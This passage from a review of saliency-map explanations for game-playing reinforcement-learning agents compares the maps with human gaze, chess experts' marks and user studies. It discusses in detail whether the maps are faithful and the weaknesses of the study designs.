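where σ is the standard deviation. It is 1 for identical patterns and close to 0 for unrelated ones, and it treats extra highlights and missing ones alike. The other measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, computed with both maps scaled to add up to 1:

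KL = Σ Q ln(ε + Q / (ε + P))

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Lower values mean closer agreement. Suppose a player looks only at an enemy. The divergence is 0 if all the agent's saliency is on the enemy, 0.69 if half of it is on the oxygen gauge, 2.30 if nine tenths of it is on the gauge, and about 36 if none is on the enemy.

Guo and colleagues chose this measure because it should penalize an agent only for ignoring what people look at. It does so only partly, because each map sums to 1 and any saliency on the gauge therefore reduces the enemy's share.

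### Agreement during training

Agents trained with different random seeds had very similar maps, with an average correlation of 0.924. Agreement with human gaze was much lower, rising from 0.170 in untrained networks to 0.320 in trained ones, so more than half of the final agreement existed before training. Guo and colleagues explain that untrained networks already respond to conspicuous image features.

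Agreement with human gaze also rose with the game score. To check whether this was specific to human gaze, the researchers compared the agents' maps with a map of motion and a map of conspicuous features (colour, orientation and intensity). The table gives the correlation between the game score and each kind of agreement, measured by CC at ten points in training.

| Game | Human gaze | Motion | Conspicuous features |
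|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.664 | 0.641 | −0.661 |
| Freeway | 0.878 | 0.765 | −0.078 |
| Frostbite | 0.791 | −0.087 | 0.688 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.910 | 0.819 | −0.586 |
| Seaquest | 0.824 | −0.116 | −0.653 |
| Average | 0.813 | 0.404 | −0.258 |

Montezuma's Revenge is missing because the agents never scored there. Human gaze has the highest correlation in every game, but in Breakout the motion map does almost as well. Guo and colleagues' conclusion that small changes in agreement reliably predict changes in performance is too strong, because score and agreement both rise during training, and any two quantities that do so will correlate. The researchers also call the correlations significant in all games, although two of those based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence narrowly miss the usual threshold (p = 0.054 in Breakout and 0.056 in Frostbite).

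A comparison of finished agents avoids this problem. Across agents trained with six other algorithms, two of them evolutionary, the correlation between score and agreement averaged 0.631 over five games, so higher-scoring agents tend to have more human-like maps. This doesn't show that the maps are faithful. Huber and colleagues found that the blur method's maps for DQNs changed little when they randomized the output layer. If the same is true of PPO agents, the growing agreement may reflect what the hidden layers detect more than what determines the action.

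### Frames just before a mistake

Guo and colleagues also used human gaze to study why agents fail. They collected 100 frames per game from just before the agent lost a life, leaving out Freeway, where the agent was nearly perfect. They inferred that the agent had overlooked something if its map was less like human gaze in these frames than usual, and that it had detected the right objects but chosen a bad action if its map was more like human gaze.

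Agreement rose in Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest but fell significantly in Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent's map for one frame leaves out an enemy that the human map marks. One Ms. Pac-Man map marks both Pac-Man and the ghost, as the human map does, but the agent runs into the ghost.

The rise may also occur because a dangerous object is right next to the player's figure just before a collision, which gives people and agents an obvious thing to agree on. The decisive mistake may also have come earlier, when the agent entered a corridor with no way out, and the last frame would not show why the agent made it. A better test would compare these frames with equally dangerous ones that the agent survived.

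Guo and colleagues ran a similar comparison on late-game screens that only human experts had reached. Agreement fell significantly in Frostbite and Montezuma's Revenge, possibly because these screens contain objects the agents had never seen. It rose in Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man, where familiar objects only become faster and more numerous. The researchers suspect that the late screens are more dangerous, but say that only controlled experiments could settle the question.

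### Why an agent may be right to look where people do not

Human gaze is an incomplete record of what matters even to the person playing. A player can glance at the oxygen gauge, remember that the tank is nearly full and not look at it again for some time. People also notice things at the edge of their vision, which Guo and colleagues call covert attention, and eye trackers don't record this. An agent without a memory, however, has to read the gauge from its current input every time the oxygen level affects its choice. Its network also processes every pixel of the frame at once, so it doesn't have to save effort by looking at only one place.

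Agreement with human gaze also depends on the agent's planning horizon. Guo and colleagues trained agents with discount factors γ between 0.1 and 0.9999 and found the highest agreement at 0.9. A reward 100 steps away keeps 0.003% of its value at γ = 0.9, 37% at the usual 0.99 and 99% at 0.9999. With values above 0.9, the maps also highlighted things that matter only later, such as the remaining lives in Breakout and the oxygen bar in Seaquest.

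The Seaquest agent with γ = 0.9 scored 15% higher than the one with γ = 0.99, and Guo and colleagues describe the oxygen bar as a distraction. But changing the discount factor affects everything the agent learns, so the higher score may have other causes. The saliency map for the γ = 0.99 agent may also be correct, because an agent that gives weight to running out of air in 100 steps has a reason to use the oxygen bar. A map without the bar would then be closer to human gaze but would misrepresent what the agent uses.

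An agent may also use a cue that a person would not think of, as the Pong agents did when they followed the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. Low agreement with human gaze can therefore mean that the map is wrong, the agent plays badly, or the agent plays well in a different way. Guo and colleagues recommend looking at frames where agent and human differ to find hypotheses for further tests. This is a sensible use of gaze data because it doesn't treat the human map as the correct answer.

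### A 2026 comparison of eye movements

*CR-Eyes* raises the further problem that two players can have similar heat maps but look around the screen in different ways. Its agent chooses where to look as well as how to move. The agent receives one patch of the screen at a time from a 5 by 5 grid, and its input consists of the last four patches. The researchers therefore know exactly where it looked without using a saliency method.

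*CR-Eyes* compares its agent with Atari-HEAD players in Asterix, H.E.R.O. and Seaquest, using a network to predict human gaze on the agent's frames. It reports that the overall maps match human ones closely in the early stages of a game, but the sequences of eye movements don't match. In one Asterix scene, the agent keeps looking at an empty area in the middle right while the player's character is at the top left. *CR-Eyes* concludes that heat maps alone are not enough to evaluate how an agent samples a scene.

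A map added up over whole games also partly measures how long each player survived. Over a whole game of Seaquest, people mostly looked at the centre of the screen, while the agent looked at the upper left, where the submarine first appears. The agent averaged only 68 points even when it could pause, compared with 64,710 for the people in the dataset, so its games were much shorter.

### Experts' marks in chess

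Puri and colleagues asked chess experts to mark the pieces that mattered for the correct move in 100 puzzles, then checked whether SARFA, their scoring formula for perturbation maps, ranked those pieces above the others. They measured this with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen marked piece has a higher score than a randomly chosen unmarked one. SARFA reached 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

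Puri and colleagues report that SARFA beat the scoring rules of Greydanus and colleagues and of Iyer and colleagues. In chess, all three rules scored the effect of removing one piece at a time. The test therefore compares scoring formulas and can't show whether blurring a region works better than removing an object. It includes no gradient maps because the chess engine, Stockfish, isn't differentiable.

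They also tested whether the result was stable by removing a random piece that the experts had considered unimportant and, in a separate test, one that SARFA had scored as unimportant. The AUC stayed at 0.92 both times. Removing an irrelevant piece therefore doesn't change the scores erratically, but an equally stable formula could still mark pieces that don't affect the engine's choice.

Chess puzzles are a favourable case for using experts as a reference. In one puzzle, Stockfish sacrifices its queen on h7. After the king captures it, the rook gives checkmate on h5 because a bishop guards the king's escape square. SARFA marks the queen, the rook and the bishop. Experts and engine are likely to agree on why the move works because the sacrifice fails if either the rook or the bishop is missing. In Atari frames, the reason for an action is rarely this clear.

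Another example is more informative about fidelity. Puri and colleagues made maps for the three best moves in the same chess position. The pawn on g7 stands out only in the map for a queen move that protects it. Since the position doesn't change, the map must depend on the move it explains, not just on which pieces look important.

They also gave chess puzzles to 40 players and concluded that SARFA's maps helped most. The paper's text and results table contradict each other on how well the scoring rule of Iyer and colleagues performed, so the order of the other methods is uncertain. Good puzzle results also don't show that the players understood the engine, since marking the piece to move and its destination would probably help them just as much.

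### Thirty-one students and two Breakout agents

Greydanus and colleagues surveyed 31 students about two agents from their hint-pixel experiment, one trained with real hints and a control trained with random ones. The students watched both agents play Breakout and answered questions, then watched the same videos with saliency maps and answered again. The table shows which agent the students thought had the more robust strategy.

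| Video | Can't tell | Agent with real hints | Control agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without maps | 16.1% (5 students) | 48.4% (15) | 35.5% (11) |
| With maps | 16.1% (5) | 25.8% (8) | 58.1% (18) |

The control agent is the sound one, because the other depends on hint pixels that would not exist in a normal game. With saliency maps, seven more students chose the control agent, and many explained that the other agent attended mainly to "the green dots". The share of students who said that the other agent got its information mainly from the hint pixels rose to 67.7%.

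These results support using maps to find a conspicuous shortcut, but the design has weaknesses. All the students saw the videos without maps first, so some may have changed their minds because they saw the videos twice or guessed what the researchers wanted to hear. A second group that watched the videos twice without maps would have shown how large this effect was.

The published totals also don't show how many students changed their minds in each direction. If seven switched to the control agent and nobody switched away, a sign test gives p = 0.016. If ten switched to it and three switched away, the net change is still seven, but p is 0.09.

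The maps were less helpful for describing the sound agent. The share of students who named the ball as its main source of information fell from 41.9% to 32.3%. Greydanus and colleagues suggest that the maps revealed the ball, the paddle and the wall at once. If so, the maps may have been correct but still made it harder to name the single most important object.

### Recognizing a map and predicting a move

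Iyer and colleagues tested object maps with 40 participants. In one task, participants correctly matched maps to clips of Pac-Man play 61.0% of the time. In another, they correctly predicted the agent's next move 58.0% of the time with object maps and 56.5% with ordinary screenshots.

Predicting an agent's move is a more demanding test of understanding than matching a map to a clip. People can do the matching partly by recognizing where the objects are, without learning how the agent chooses, but to predict a move they have to know what the agent will do about those objects. Anyone who knows the game can already guess from a screenshot that the agent will avoid the ghosts and eat the pellets. A map can improve on that guess only in frames where the agent departs from what a sensible player would do, so a test on those frames might have found a larger benefit.

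### Maps combined with other explanations

A 2019 laboratory experiment compared object saliency with reward decomposition, which splits the agent's prediction of future reward into its sources. For example, a Seaquest agent's estimate of 15 points might consist of 12 for shooting enemies, 5 for rescuing divers and −2 for the risk of losing a life. The researchers divided 124 participants among four conditions: no explanation, saliency maps, bars showing the decomposed rewards, or both maps and bars. The participants then described how an agent in a simple strategy game made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

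Only the group with both explanations did significantly better than the group with neither. With about 31 people per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from the maps alone. The result makes sense because a saliency map can mark an enemy without showing whether the agent expects to gain or lose points from it, and a reward bar can show an expected loss without showing which object is responsible.

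*Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, by Huber and colleagues, tested its combination of LRP maps and strategy summaries on 133 participants. The participants saw summaries of Pac-Man agents that had learned different strategies. These summaries showed scenes chosen either at random or for their importance, with or without the maps. Participants then described what each agent was doing and chose between agents.

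Selecting important scenes clearly improved people's understanding, but adding saliency maps made no significant difference on most measures. There was some evidence that the maps helped people identify what information the agent used. This fits the survey by Greydanus and colleagues, in which students became better at naming the hint pixels. A strategy is a pattern over many situations, so it isn't surprising that a well-chosen set of scenes reveals more about it than highlights on each frame.

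### No direct comparison of the three kinds

None of these user studies tested gradient, perturbation and object maps on the same participants. Greydanus and colleagues compared blur maps with plain video, Iyer and colleagues compared object maps with screenshots, and the 2019 experiment compared object saliency with a different type of explanation. The chess players saw maps from several scoring rules, but no gradient maps. Comparing 58.1% in one study with 58.0% in another would not be a valid way to rank the methods, because the tasks, agents and participants all differ.

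A fair comparison would use all three kinds of map to explain the same output of one agent on the same set of frames. Each participant would see every kind, in varying order and on different frames, and then predict what the agent does when the researchers change the game, for example by moving the coin in CoinRun. Some participants should also get maps of a different agent without being told. If these swapped maps made people equally confident, their confidence would not depend on the agent the map was supposed to explain.

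### Persuasive maps and faithful maps

A heat map can match human gaze without explaining the agent's behaviour. Guo and colleagues trained a gaze-prediction network that receives only game frames and produces heat maps centred on the objects that skilled players watch. Presented as explanations of an agent, these heat maps would look sensible and agree perfectly with the human reference. They would also be the same for a champion agent, an agent that relies on a shortcut and an untrained agent, because the network has no access to any of them.

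People can't detect this kind of error by looking at the map, because they judge it by their own idea of how to play. The students in the Breakout survey reached the right conclusion because the blur map happened to mark the hint pixels. If it had marked only the ball for both agents, it would have matched what most students already believed, and they would have had no reason to suspect a shortcut.

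A faithful map can still leave readers unable to predict what the agent will do, because it shows what the agent's choice depended on but not how. In the Ms. Pac-Man frame just before the collision, the blur map marks Pac-Man and the ghost. Suppose the map is correct and the agent's choice did depend on both. A viewer would reasonably expect the agent to avoid the ghost, but the agent runs into it.
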